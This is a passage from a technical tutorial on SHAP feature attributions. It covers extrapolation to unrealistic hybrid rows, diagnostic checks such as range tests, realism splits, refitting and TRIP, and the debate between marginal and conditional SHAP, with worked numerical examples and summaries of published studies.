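    old  = f(row)
    save (b, kept, row, old)
    for each feature j, in a random order:
        row[j] = x[j]
        add j to kept
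        new = f(row)
        save (b, kept, row, new, j, new - old)
        old = new
attribution of j = average of the changes (new - old) saved for j
```

Each pass turns a background row into the explained row, one feature at a time. The change in the prediction at each step counts towards the feature just switched. The average of a feature's changes over all passes estimates its marginal SHAP attribution. With 13 features, 1,000 passes take 14,000 predictions, of which 12,000 are for hybrids. Every coalition size occurs once per pass, so the rows need no reweighting.

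The procedure uses only the model's ordinary prediction function, so it also works for interventional TreeSHAP. The function must return the quantity that SHAP explained, which for many tree classifiers is log-odds rather than a probability.

The averages should match the SHAP library's attributions to within sampling error. If they don't, the library probably used a different output, different background data, or the path-dependent version of TreeSHAP, which has no hybrids to rebuild.

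A wrapper around Kernel SHAP also records the rows, but they are harder to use. Lee and colleagues explain that when Kernel SHAP draws the same coalition twice, it increases the weight of the existing entry in its regression instead of adding a new one. The analyst would have to recover those weights to know how much each hybrid counted.

### Ruling out sampling noise

Two runs of SHAP on the same prediction can disagree only because they drew different rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens. They explained each prediction five times, with 100 background rows each time, on four public datasets and several types of model.

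In the main example, a neural network gave a German loan applicant a 94% probability of being a bad credit risk. No two runs had the same three features with the largest attributions. The attribution for the applicant's existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from second to eleventh. A typical applicant had a much steadier explanation, with the same three features at the top in at least four of the five runs.

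Larger backgrounds reduced the disagreement between runs. For the same type of network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers with ten features, the top three features differed in 49% of pairs of runs with 100 background rows and in 19% with 1,600. With only ten features, Kernel SHAP could use all 1,024 possible coalitions, so the choice of background rows probably caused most of the disagreement.

The German data have 16 features, which form 65,536 coalitions, and Kernel SHAP used at most 1,024 of them. Even with every training row in the background, the top three features differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for neural networks. The seed that should control the choice of coalitions had no effect in this setting, which is another reason to save the rows.

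Hwang and colleagues also measured the overall distance between two sets of attributions, and by that measure the runs looked almost identical. When several features have similar attributions, tiny changes can reorder them. Anyone who reports a ranking should therefore check the ranks as well as the sizes of the attributions.

We can estimate the noise in each attribution from the changes saved in the procedure above. If $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the changes saved for feature $j$, the standard error of its attribution after $R$ passes is $s_j/\sqrt{R}$.

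More passes don't remove a recurring error. If the model is wrong by −1000 whenever feature A is present and B is absent, and A has no other effect, A's attribution after 1,000 passes is about −500, with a standard error of 16. Four times as many passes would halve the standard error, but the attribution would still be about −500.

### Comparing predictions with the normal range

The next step is to plot the predictions for the hybrids beside those for real rows and mark the lowest and highest possible values of the target. An impossible prediction, such as the house price of −1000 for one of house 63's hybrids, is then easy to see.

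Some hybrids will get predictions just outside the range of real predictions by chance. If the range comes from $n$ held-out real rows, the prediction for another real row from the same source has at most a $2/(n+1)$ chance of falling outside it, or about 2% for 100 rows. If 20% of the hybrids' predictions fall outside, the model is giving those hybrids predictions that it rarely gives to real rows.

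A quicker check is whether any attribution exceeds the gap between the highest and lowest predictions for real rows. Recorded house values in the Boston table run from 5 to 50, so an attribution of 448 clearly fails this check.

For a classifier, both checks work better on log-odds. Probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999999 look almost the same on a plot, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 16.1, so an extremely large interaction may be visible only in log-odds.

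Range checks miss predictions that look ordinary, such as the 14.17 for one of row 205's hybrids. Such cases are more likely to stand out in a plot of each hybrid's prediction against the hybrid's distance from the nearest real row. One can also sort the saved changes by size and read the rows behind the largest ones. A large change to or from a row unlike any real house deserves attention even when both predictions look normal.

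### Large attributions with opposite signs

Extrapolation can produce two large attributions that nearly cancel, so it helps to look for such pairs among features that depend on each other. These pairs can also be correct, as in the formula profit = revenue − costs.

We can use the saved passes to help tell the two cases apart. For a suspicious pair, we can average the first feature's changes over the passes where it switched before the second feature, and separately over the passes where it switched after.

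In the earlier example with attributions of +260 and −250, the first feature changes the prediction by 510 when it switches first and by 10 when it switches second. In the profit formula, revenue adds 1,000 either way. A gap as large as the first feature's means that one feature's effect depends heavily on the other in rows where the two features disagree, though they normally agree.

A pair of features that shows no gap may still have attributions that rest on unrealistic rows. In the two-currency example, the model $100X_1-179X_2$ gives attributions of 200 and −179, and the order makes no difference because the model is linear. Yet $21X_2$ fits the data equally well. Refitting, described below, can reveal the problem.

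The sum of the two features' attributions is often more reliable than either attribution alone, because an error that recurs whenever SHAP replaces one feature but not the other cancels out in the sum.

### Splitting an attribution by realism

Mase and colleagues divide each attribution into a part from realistic differences and a part from unrealistic ones. A difference is the change in the prediction when one feature switches value, so it involves two rows. The analyst first has to label every row as realistic or unrealistic, for instance by checking whether it resembles some real row on every feature.

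The two rows of a difference can have different labels. The cautious choice is to keep these mixed differences separate and treat them as unreliable, because an error in either row's prediction directly changes the difference.

We can try this on the two patients from the earlier example, with patient B as the only background row. The predictions below are invented, and we count only the two impossible rows as unrealistic.

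| Kept from A | Predicted stroke risk | Row |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | Patient B |
| Age | 8% | Possible |
| Systolic | 28% | Impossible |
| Diastolic | 15% | Possible |
| Age and systolic | 13% | Impossible |
| Age and diastolic | 6% | Possible |
| Systolic and diastolic | 7% | Possible |
| Everything | 1% | Patient A |

The attribution of systolic pressure is

$$\tfrac13(28-20)+\tfrac16(13-8)+\tfrac16(7-15)+\tfrac13(1-6)=+0.5$$

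The first two differences end at an impossible row and add 3.5 percentage points. The other two involve only possible rows and subtract 3. The same calculation for all three features gives:

| Feature | Attribution | Both rows possible | One row impossible | Both rows impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −10.0 | −7.5 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Systolic | +0.5 | −3.0 | +3.5 | 0 |
| Diastolic | −9.5 | −2.0 | −7.5 | 0 |
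| Total | −19.0 | −12.5 | −4.0 | −2.5 |

According to SHAP, A's low systolic pressure slightly raised the predicted risk. The differences between possible rows have the opposite sign, so the positive attribution depends entirely on impossible patients, as does most of the large attribution for diastolic pressure.

The −3.0 is not a corrected attribution, because the parts from possible rows add up to −12.5 instead of −19, and leaving out the other rows removes half of the weight for systolic pressure but only a sixth for age. A large unreliable part also doesn't prove that the predictions behind it are wrong. For example, the profit formula still gives the right answer for an unusual hybrid.

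A small unreliable part can also be misleading, because changes of +500 and −500 would cancel out. So it helps to report the average absolute value of the doubtful changes.

Splitting the differences between predictions works better than splitting the individual predictions. Adding 100 to every prediction wouldn't change the attributions or the differences, but it could change the total from unrealistic rows if we split individual predictions.

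Mase and colleagues applied their split to the first passenger in the *Titanic* data. With the average passenger as the baseline, a substantial part of the explanation came from unrealistic differences. The average passenger has a fractional sex and ticket class. If similarity requires an exact match on sex, every change credited to sex involves at least one unrealistic input, so the whole result can depend on how mixed differences are treated.

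With all real passengers as baselines, the unrealistic part of the explanation was small. For row 205 of the Boston data, explained against the average row, the paper attributes the unrealistic part entirely to unrealistic combinations of values, because it treats all the Boston columns as continuous. But one column records whether an area borders the Charles River, so its average isn't a possible value either. The other twelve columns can still form many unrealistic combinations.

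### Refitting the model

Impossible rows have no true outcomes, but we can see how much freedom the data leave by training other models. They should predict held-out rows about as well as the original, and they should differ in type as well as in random seed. All of them then make predictions for the saved hybrids. For two models $f$ and $g$, a simple measure is

$$\frac{\text{average of }|f-g|\text{ over hybrids}}{\text{average of }|f-g|\text{ over held-out real rows}}$$

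A ratio near 1 means the models agree about as closely on hybrids as on real rows. The ratio would be very large for the spline formula and the tree from the earlier example, because they agree on every real row but not on the impossible ones.

To see whether the disagreement affects the explanation, we run each model through the same passes, with the same background rows and feature orders, so that sampling noise affects all the models in much the same way. The models should also agree on the explained row, since otherwise SHAP divides a different total for each model.

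Refitting a model with only the seed changed can give false reassurance. Ridge regression has a single best set of coefficients, so it would return the same attributions on the two-currency data however often we refitted it. Random forests also extrapolate in similar ways to each other. Agreement among models of one type may therefore show only that they extrapolate in the same way.

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) compares two boosted-tree models, LightGBM and XGBoost, trained to detect malware from properties of Windows program files. On one dataset, each had an AUC of 0.990, meaning it would rank a random malicious file above a random harmless one 99% of the time.

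They then added up to 100 exact copies of existing features per group and measured how much attribution the originals lost. The copies contained no new information and the two detectors had the same headline accuracy, but their attributions changed very differently. In the LightGBM detector, the loss averaged 44.6% and settled between 40% and 50%. In the XGBoost detector, it averaged 37.9%, but some groups of features lost more than 80% and others briefly gained attribution.

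The detectors were not equally good by every measure. When LightGBM flagged a file as malicious, it was right 99.1% of the time, compared with 94.3% for XGBoost, so it is wise to match models on more than one score. Mohseni and colleagues also compared attributions rather than predictions for hybrids, so their result cannot separate the effect of extrapolation from that of other differences between the programs.

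Retraining seems to matter most for small datasets. On datasets of 392 and 988 rows, Hwang and colleagues found that retraining with a new seed usually changed the explanation more than drawing new background rows did. On two datasets of about 45,000 rows, drawing new background rows had the larger effect.

### Changing the background data

Each recorded pass uses a single background row, so we can group the passes by background row and see which rows produce a suspicious attribution. This needs no new predictions if each row has enough passes.

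In the example with attributions of +260 and −250, a background row $(b,b)$ gives the first feature an attribution of $260-b-2.5b^2$:

| Background row | Gap to explain | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 | +260 | −250 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | +192.5 | −187.5 |
| (9, 9) | 1 | +48.5 | −47.5 |
| (10, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attributions shrink as the background row approaches the explained row, because the hybrids become less unusual. But they shrink too slowly to make the explanation sensible. With the background row (9, 9), SHAP still explains a gap of 1 with attributions of nearly 50.

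If only a few background rows give extreme results, they may contain errors or be very unlike the explained row. If nearly all the background rows give extreme results, drawing a new sample the same way won't help.

Switching to a different population is harder to interpret. It changes the comparison that SHAP explains, so the attributions should change somewhat even if every hybrid is realistic. We can partly control for this by choosing two backgrounds with the same average prediction but different shares of unrealistic hybrids, so that SHAP divides the same total in both cases. A large shift in the attributions would then suggest that the unrealistic hybrids are responsible, although the backgrounds may differ in other relevant ways.

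Getting the same explanation on every run does not show that it passes this check. Hwang and colleagues got very consistent explanations when they replaced the background with k-means centres, which changes the baseline for each prediction. But for a decision tree trained on the 45,000 borrowers, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples of the same size.

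### TRIP, a test for random forests

*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a formal test for extrapolation in permutation importance, which shuffles one column at a time. The test uses the fact that a tree's prediction for a row comes from the training rows in the same leaf. If those training rows are far from the row being predicted, the tree is extrapolating.

A tree might send the impossible patient with a blood pressure of 102/106 to a leaf whose real patients have pressures like 145/108. The prediction then comes from people whose systolic pressure is 43 units higher. TRIP averages such distances over all the training rows that share a leaf with the impossible patient's row, across all the trees in the forest.

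The test has four steps:

1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest.
2. Shuffle one real feature and calculate the average leaf distance for each row.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column instead, which cannot break any relationship.
4. For each row, take the difference between the two distances. Randomly swap the labels within these pairs many times to see how often chance alone would produce an average difference as large as the real one.

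The result is a p-value for each feature. A low value means shuffling the feature moves rows further from the training data than shuffling pure noise does.

In simulations with 500 rows and eight features, TRIP detected two features with a correlation of 0.75, giving them p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. TRIP also detected a pair of features placed on a circle, which were uncorrelated but completely dependent. For features with correlations of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, and ordinary permutation importance exaggerated their importance only slightly.

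On a dataset of 178 Italian wines, the features with the most inflated importance scores, such as proline and alcohol, also had lower p-values. Foote and Krizanc judged inflation against conditional permutation importance, which shuffles a feature only among similar rows and, like other restricted shuffling, is an imperfect reference. The results show that TRIP finds features whose shuffling creates unusual rows, but they are weaker evidence that the forest predicts badly for those rows.

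The test stops working when there are many features. In simulations with up to 250 features and no more than 150 rows, distances for dependent and independent features became too similar to tell apart with every distance measure tried. To address this, Foote and Krizanc first combine the features into a few components. When they did this for 630 genes from prostate cancer patients, the results were only suggestive, partly because just 34 patients were available for testing.

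The idea behind TRIP should carry over to SHAP, because we can calculate leaf distances for SHAP's hybrid rows too. But the test doesn't transfer directly. TRIP changes one feature at a time, while a SHAP hybrid can have many replaced features, so it isn't fair to compare its leaf distances with those from a single shuffled noise column. Comparing them with leaf distances for held-out real rows would be better.

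TRIP has two other limits when used to check SHAP. It adds a column before training, so it tests a new forest instead of the one already in use. It also measures distance over all features, including those the model ignores. If a forest never splits on a duplicate column, replacing that column's value moves the row away from real data without changing any prediction. TRIP would then report a problem even though the column's marginal SHAP attribution would correctly be zero.

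Leaf distances are harder to interpret with boosted trees, because each tree corrects the ones before it and the final prediction is not an average of outcomes from the leaves.

### Which check finds which problem

| Check | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More passes and repeated runs | Rankings that change by chance | Stable errors from unrealistic rows |
| Range of predictions | The −1000 for house 63 | The 14.17 for row 205 |
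| Size of attributions | The 448 for property tax | Distortion in probabilities and most forests |
| Order of switching | The pair +260 and −250 | The linear pair 200 and −179 |
| Split by realism | Attributions that depend on rows flagged as unrealistic, even if their predictions look normal | Bad rows that pass the similarity rule |
| Refitting | The formula and the tree that disagree off the data | Models that all extrapolate in the same way |
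| Results by background row | Attributions that come from a few background rows | Errors that nearly every background row produces |
| Leaf distances | Forest predictions that come from distant training rows | Problems in tables with many features |

The range and size checks are a sensible start because they take minutes and produce few false alarms. If they find nothing and the prediction matters, the most useful next steps are the split, which shows which attributions depend on doubtful rows, and the refitting check, which shows whether the predictions for those rows are arbitrary.

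### Thresholds and reporting

There is no agreed threshold for how much extrapolation is too much. Borgonovo and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had systematically measured how much SHAP extrapolates. Foote and Krizanc advise against relying on the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05, because even slight inflation can change the order of features with similar importance.

A threshold would also be hard to validate. Attribution methods define importance differently, so Mase and colleagues argue that no test of how well the methods recover known true attributions could settle which is best. A warning threshold would be hard to calibrate for the same reason, except in simulations where someone has chosen the true function.

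Testing the specific claim someone wants to make is more practical. In the stroke example, age lowers the predicted risk more than diastolic pressure does, both in the full attributions (−10 against −9.5) and in the parts that come from possible rows (−7.5 against −2). The claim that systolic pressure raises the predicted risk holds only in the full attributions, so an analyst shouldn't make it.

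A developer can also deliberately change how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs so that SHAP hides a feature the model uses. Auditors therefore have a reason to inspect the hybrid rows even when an explanation looks reasonable.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, and describe it as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. It asks for the model and the exact output explained, the definition of each feature, the background data, the value function, the sampling method and budget, and the known failure modes that apply. For marginal SHAP on dependent features, a useful report would add:

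- the share of hybrids flagged as unrealistic, with the rule used and the share of held-out real rows that the same rule flags
- the lowest and highest predictions for hybrids and for real rows
- each important attribution split into realistic, mixed and unrealistic parts
- the attributions from at least one other accurate model of a different type
- the standard errors, or the range over several runs

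The checklist's worked example, a credit-risk model explained with interventional TreeSHAP and 1,000 reference rows, shows why these additions are needed. Under known failure modes, it lists a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. That correlation makes unrealistic hybrids likely, but it doesn't show whether they affected the attributions.

The example also reports no sampling error, on the grounds that TreeSHAP is exact. But it is exact only for the chosen reference rows, and if those are a sample of the training data, another sample would give somewhat different attributions. The example's evidence of quality is a good score on a test that adds random noise to the inputs. This noise can itself create unrealistic rows, so a good score doesn't show that the explanation is free of them.

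## Conditional SHAP and the dispute over what an explanation should describe

Conditional SHAP fills in absent features with values that are likely given the remaining features. With a perfect estimate of those values, the model would never make a prediction for an impossible row. But conditional SHAP also gives attributions to features the model doesn't use, and its estimates can be badly wrong where data are sparse. Researchers still disagree about whether it measures something more useful than marginal SHAP does or just something different.

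### Drawing likely values

We can estimate the value of a coalition by drawing likely values for the absent features and running the model on the completed rows. Alternatively, we can train a second model to predict the first model's output from the kept features alone. The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) offers both approaches.

Aas and colleagues proposed three ways to draw the values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes each step by step.

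The Gaussian method treats the whole table as a multivariate normal distribution, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ estimated from the training rows. Given the kept values $x_S$, the absent features are then also normal, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S}+\Sigma_{\bar SS}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S)$$

and covariance $\Sigma_{\bar S\bar S}-\Sigma_{\bar SS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{S\bar S}$. For two standardised features with correlation $r$, this means drawing $X_2$ with mean $rx_1$ and variance $1-r^2$. If $r=0.95$ and $x_1=2$, the draws centre on 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.31.

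The copula method suits columns that are skewed or otherwise far from normal. It converts each value to the point on a standard normal distribution that matches its rank in the column. It then applies the Gaussian method and converts the draws back using each column's own distribution. The filled-in values stay within the range seen in the data, so a capital gain can't become negative. The relationships between columns still have to resemble those of a normal distribution.

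The nearby-row method takes the absent values from real rows that resemble the explained row on the features in $S$. It calculates a distance $D_k$ to each training row, adjusted for the scale and correlation of the kept features, and gives the row a weight of $w_k=e^{-D_k^2/2\sigma^2}$. It keeps the rows with the largest weights until they make up, say, 95% of the total weight, and estimates

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,f\bigl(x_S,x^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

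The analyst chooses $\sigma$. If it is very small, the average depends on a handful of rows. If it is very large, all rows count equally and the result is marginal SHAP.

These three versions of conditional SHAP make unrealistic inputs rarer but don't eliminate them, because they still run the model on artificial rows. The nearby-row method uses hybrids, though from two similar rows. A normal distribution fitted to blood pressures can produce a diastolic pressure above the systolic one.

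### Generative and surrogate models

Neural networks can estimate the same averages without assuming a particular distribution. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues developed two such methods in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2020).

Their generative method starts with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each row into a short code and rebuilds the row from it. A third network estimates the code from the kept features alone. The method fills in a coalition by drawing a code from this third network and decoding it into a complete row. A single trained generator works for every coalition and can be used with any model that uses the same data.

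Their surrogate method skips the artificial rows. It trains a network $g$ to predict the model's output when some features are hidden, by minimising

$$\mathcal L=E_{x}\,E_{S}\bigl[f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr]^2$$

Here $x$ is a real row and $S$ is a coalition drawn according to the Shapley weights. For a classifier, the loss also averages over the classes. In each training step, the method records the prediction for a real row, replaces the features outside $S$ with −1, which never occurs in the data, and adjusts $g$ to predict the recorded output from the altered row.

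This works because the mean is the single number with the smallest average squared error. The best $g(x_S)$ is therefore the average of $f$ over rows that share the values $x_S$, which is the conditional value function.

The surrogate is trained only on the original model's predictions for real rows, so two models that make the same predictions for those rows produce identical training data. The original model's predictions for other inputs therefore have no effect on the surrogate. The surrogate can still be inaccurate, especially for values of $x_S$ that occur in few rows.

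Frye and colleagues found that the surrogate was more accurate than the generator on all four datasets they tested and needed about a tenth as many model runs. One dataset had only ten yes/no features, so they could find the exact averages by counting matching people. The surrogate's mean squared error there was 0.0441, close to the lowest possible value of 0.0436, compared with 0.0536 for the generator and 0.0634 for marginal averaging.

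### An outlier detector with a known explanation

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues compared both kinds of SHAP on artificial data where they knew which features should matter. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features. Each row had a hidden value of 0 or 1. In 99% of rows, all 20 features were noisy copies of it. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were noisy copies of the opposite value.

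An isolation forest separated the outliers from the other rows perfectly. An outlier's first five features break the pattern, so a correct explanation should give them the five largest attributions. Frye and colleagues counted any other result as an error.

Marginal SHAP got about a quarter of the explanations wrong when there was almost no noise, and two thirds when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. In the plotted example, the seventh feature got a larger attribution than three of the first five. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors at every noise level.

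The errors come from the hybrid rows. About half of the background rows have the opposite hidden value from the explained row, so combining the two mixes zeros and ones. The detector then flags these hybrids as outliers even when the coalition contains none of the five odd features.

The comparison favours conditional SHAP in one respect, because Frye and colleagues knew the distribution that generated the data and could draw from it directly. With real data, the conditional explanations would also contain estimation error.

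### Which estimator works best

Olsen and colleagues tested many estimators on simulated data with eight normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the true attributions. The methods that assumed a normal distribution were usually the most accurate. When the researchers switched to a skewed distribution, the Gaussian method did worse.

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) extended the comparison to TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables. TabPFN can predict from any subset of features without further training, so one can apply it to each coalition separately. In a simulation with strong interactions between features, it performed best among the methods that predict the model's output directly.

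Because the true attributions are unknown for real data, both studies score an estimator by the average of $[f(x)-\hat v(S)]^2$ over coalitions and test rows. This score equals the estimator's mean squared error plus an unknown constant that is the same for every method. Comparing two methods' scores therefore shows which has the lower error and by how much, but a single score doesn't show how close a method is to the truth.

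| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Diabetes, 10 | Wine, 11 | Census, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Nearby rows | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Surrogate network, after Frye and colleagues | 1.244 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
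| Random forest for each coalition | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Boosted trees for each coalition | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| TabPFN for each coalition | 1.136 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

The abalone model predicts age from shell and weight measurements, which have an average correlation of 0.89. Marginal averaging scores about 7.5 worse than TabPFN on this dataset, so its coalition values must typically differ from the true conditional averages by at least 2.7 (the square root of 7.5), in the units of the predicted age.

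The best estimator depends on the model. TabPFN did best for the smooth models on abalone and diabetes, while trees did best for the tree-based models on wine and census. On wine, TabPFN closed only about a fifth of the gap between marginal averaging and the random forest, although Olsen and Christensen describe it as only slightly worse than trees for the tree-based models.

The surrogate network scored worse than marginal averaging on both the wine and census data. In Frye and colleagues' own test on census data, which used a different model, their surrogate scored better (0.025 against 0.034). An analyst who uses a surrogate should check its score, because replacing marginal SHAP with a poor conditional estimate can increase the error.

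The computation required grows quickly with the number of features. With 14 features, there are 16,382 coalitions between the empty and full ones. Fitting boosted trees to each of them took 35 days of processor time, whereas the TabPFN version in the table took about three days on a graphics card. Linear regressions are much faster to fit. In *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, Aanes (2025) fitted over two million of them within minutes in one case.

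### Attributions for features the model ignores

Even when estimated perfectly, conditional SHAP gives nonzero attributions to features that have no effect on the model's output. This happens in the copied-feature example, and also when the dependence is weaker. Suppose the model is $f=10X_1$, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standardised normal features with a correlation of 0.8. For the row (1, 1), the prediction is 10 and the average prediction is 0.

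| Features kept | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1$ | 10 | 10 |
| $X_2$ | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

Marginal SHAP gives 10 to $X_1$ and 0 to $X_2$. Conditional SHAP gives 6 and 4, because knowing that $X_2=1$ raises the expected value of $X_1$ to 0.8.

For the row (0, 1), the model's prediction equals the average, but conditional SHAP gives −4 to $X_1$ and +4 to $X_2$. The expected prediction is 8 when only $X_2 = 1$ is known, and it returns to the average once $X_1 = 0$ is also known.

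The explanation can also change when the analyst adds a column that the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs were age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. When they also included body mass index in the conditional calculation, body mass index received attributions and the other features became less important.

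Conditional SHAP can be useful in an audit. If a bank removes gender from a model but keeps features that reveal it, conditional SHAP can still give gender an attribution. But the attribution doesn't prove that the model uses those features because they reveal gender, and an ordinary correlation analysis would also find those features.

### Errors where data are sparse

Zhao and colleagues show how estimation error can give credit to a feature that should have none. Their model is $f=10X_2$, and the two features are independent, so the correct attribution of $X_1$ is zero under both marginal and conditional SHAP. In a sample of 100 rows, one row, (5, 1), has a value of $X_1$ far above all the others.

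To explain this row, suppose we average predictions over rows with exactly matching values. Only the row itself has $X_1=5$, so the average for $X_1$ alone is 10, although it should be 0. The average for $X_2$ alone is also 10, which is correct. The attribution of $X_1$ is then

$$\phi_1\approx\tfrac12(10-0)+\tfrac12(10-10)=5$$

Accepting similar rows instead of exact matches solves this for ordinary values of $X_1$, but the outlier has no similar rows.

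Assuming a normal distribution doesn't fully solve the problem either. In 100 rows, two independent features could easily have a correlation of 0.1 by chance. The Gaussian method would then extrapolate that correlation to $X_1=5$, five standard deviations from the mean, and estimate $X_2$ to be about 0.5. This makes the average for $X_1$ alone 5 and its attribution 2.5.

Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in surrogate networks. They added a column of pure noise to the bicycle-rental and census data, drawn from a normal distribution centered on 0 in 99.9% of rows and on 10 in the rest. The training sets had about 15,000 and 33,000 rows, so only about 15 and 33 rows would have had values near 10.

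They then explained 100 predictions for rows with ordinary noise values and 100 for rows with rare ones. On both datasets, the noise column got high attributions in the rows with rare values, although its correct attribution was zero. A surrogate can therefore have a good average score and still give poor explanations for unusual rows.

Marginal SHAP is less sensitive to dataset size. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, its attributions stabilized by about 1,000 rows, while the surrogate's attributions on the census data were still changing much more at 10,000. Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off between errors from too little data and errors from overly simple assumptions. Marginal SHAP's independence assumption makes its estimates stable, but more data won't remove the errors that assumption causes.

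### The argument for intervening on inputs

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal SHAP is the right method in principle, not just a convenient approximation. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the model. Those numbers cause the output, however the real characteristics affect one another.

To find the effect of one input, we can set it by hand and leave the others alone. The other inputs then keep their usual distribution, because typing a new number into one field doesn't change the rest. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" means setting a value rather than observing it,

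$$E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Conditional averaging also changes the other inputs, so it mixes their effects with the effect of the input under study. Janzing and colleagues therefore advise against "improving" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

Rozenfeld adds that, for two features, conditional SHAP averages the attributions from two incompatible causal assumptions, that $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and that $X_2$ causes $X_1$. For $f=10X_1$ and the row (1, 1), the first assumption gives attributions of 10 and 0, and the second gives 2 and 8. Averaging each feature's two attributions gives 6 and 4, the conditional SHAP values above. Rozenfeld concludes that the method treats correlation as causation.

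This conclusion holds if we read the attributions as causal effects. But we can also read them as measures of information, meaning how much each value changes our best guess of the prediction. On that reading, $X_2$ deserves credit because it helps us guess the prediction, and giving it credit doesn't imply that it affects the prediction causally.

### The argument against impossible inputs

Frye and colleagues reply that marginal SHAP runs the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, so it doesn't study the model's inputs in a controlled way. Marginal SHAP can also give different explanations for two models that behave identically on real data, as with the two currency formulas, while conditional SHAP gives both the same explanation.

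They demonstrated this with a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They trained it further, penalizing any change in its output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network had the same test accuracy and agreed with the original on 98.5% of the data. The overall importance that marginal SHAP assigned to sex fell to zero, but conditional SHAP's explanations of the two networks stayed similar.

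Janzing and colleagues' argument suggests that an attribution of zero is correct for the sex field, because the new network no longer responds to it. But an auditor would be wrong to read the zero as evidence of equal treatment. The decisions are nearly the same as before, and the other columns can supply much of the missing information.

Mase and colleagues, who proposed cohort Shapley, also reject explanations that depend on impossible inputs. Rozenfeld's reply is that such inputs are only a practical problem. This is a good reply for rare combinations, since someone could collect more of them, but it is weaker for impossible ones, which nobody can collect.

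Impossible inputs are sometimes relevant, though. A faulty data feed could send a stroke model a systolic pressure below the diastolic one, and the model's developer would want to know how it responds. Marginal SHAP evaluates the model on that kind of input, but it mixes the result into the explanation of a prediction for an ordinary patient.

### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues say the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal SHAP for explaining a particular model and conditional SHAP for learning about the process behind the data. They tested this with one experiment for each purpose.

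For the first, they trained a logistic regression to predict loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

That result follows almost directly from the definitions, because moving a feature to its average in a logistic regression changes the log-odds by exactly the feature's marginal attribution. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others, but paying off a loan usually changes several columns at once. Because the log-odds are linear in the features, the test provides little evidence about models that extrapolate wildly.

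For the second, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They chose 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then trained a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. Conditional SHAP's ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP's, because it gave some credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped.

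Switching from a lasso to an elastic net, which tends to spread weight across correlated features, also helped marginal SHAP recover more of the true genes. So if the goal is to learn about the data, the choice of model can matter as well as the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP.

Kumar and colleagues object to marginal SHAP because it evaluates the model on impossible inputs, and to conditional SHAP because it credits features that the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues answer that each method is meaningful in the right setting.

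Stating the purpose of an explanation helps an analyst decide whether an unused feature should get credit, but it doesn't solve the problem of extrapolation. If the analyst chooses marginal SHAP to study a model, the attributions still depend on the model's predictions for impossible rows. Conditional SHAP avoids those predictions, but the analyst can't use it to tell which inputs the model responds to.

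### Disagreement with the true coefficients

A simulation by two Bank of England staff shows why it matters what we compare an explanation with. Cickovic and Serafino describe it in *Explainability in machine learning* (June 2026), a post on the Bank Underground blog. They created tables of 50,000 rows and 50 features, in which the outcome was a linear combination of the features plus noise. The features were independent in one version and had a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 in the other.

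They fitted a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network, and ranked the features with SHAP and three other methods. They compared the top ten with the coefficients used to create the data, and repeated the whole process 500 times. A rank agreement of 1 means the features are in the same order in both rankings.

Agreement was close to 1 when features were independent. When they were correlated, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and some runs had negative agreement. In many runs, features with little or no true importance moved into the top ranks. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that methods like SHAP are unreliable under realistic conditions.

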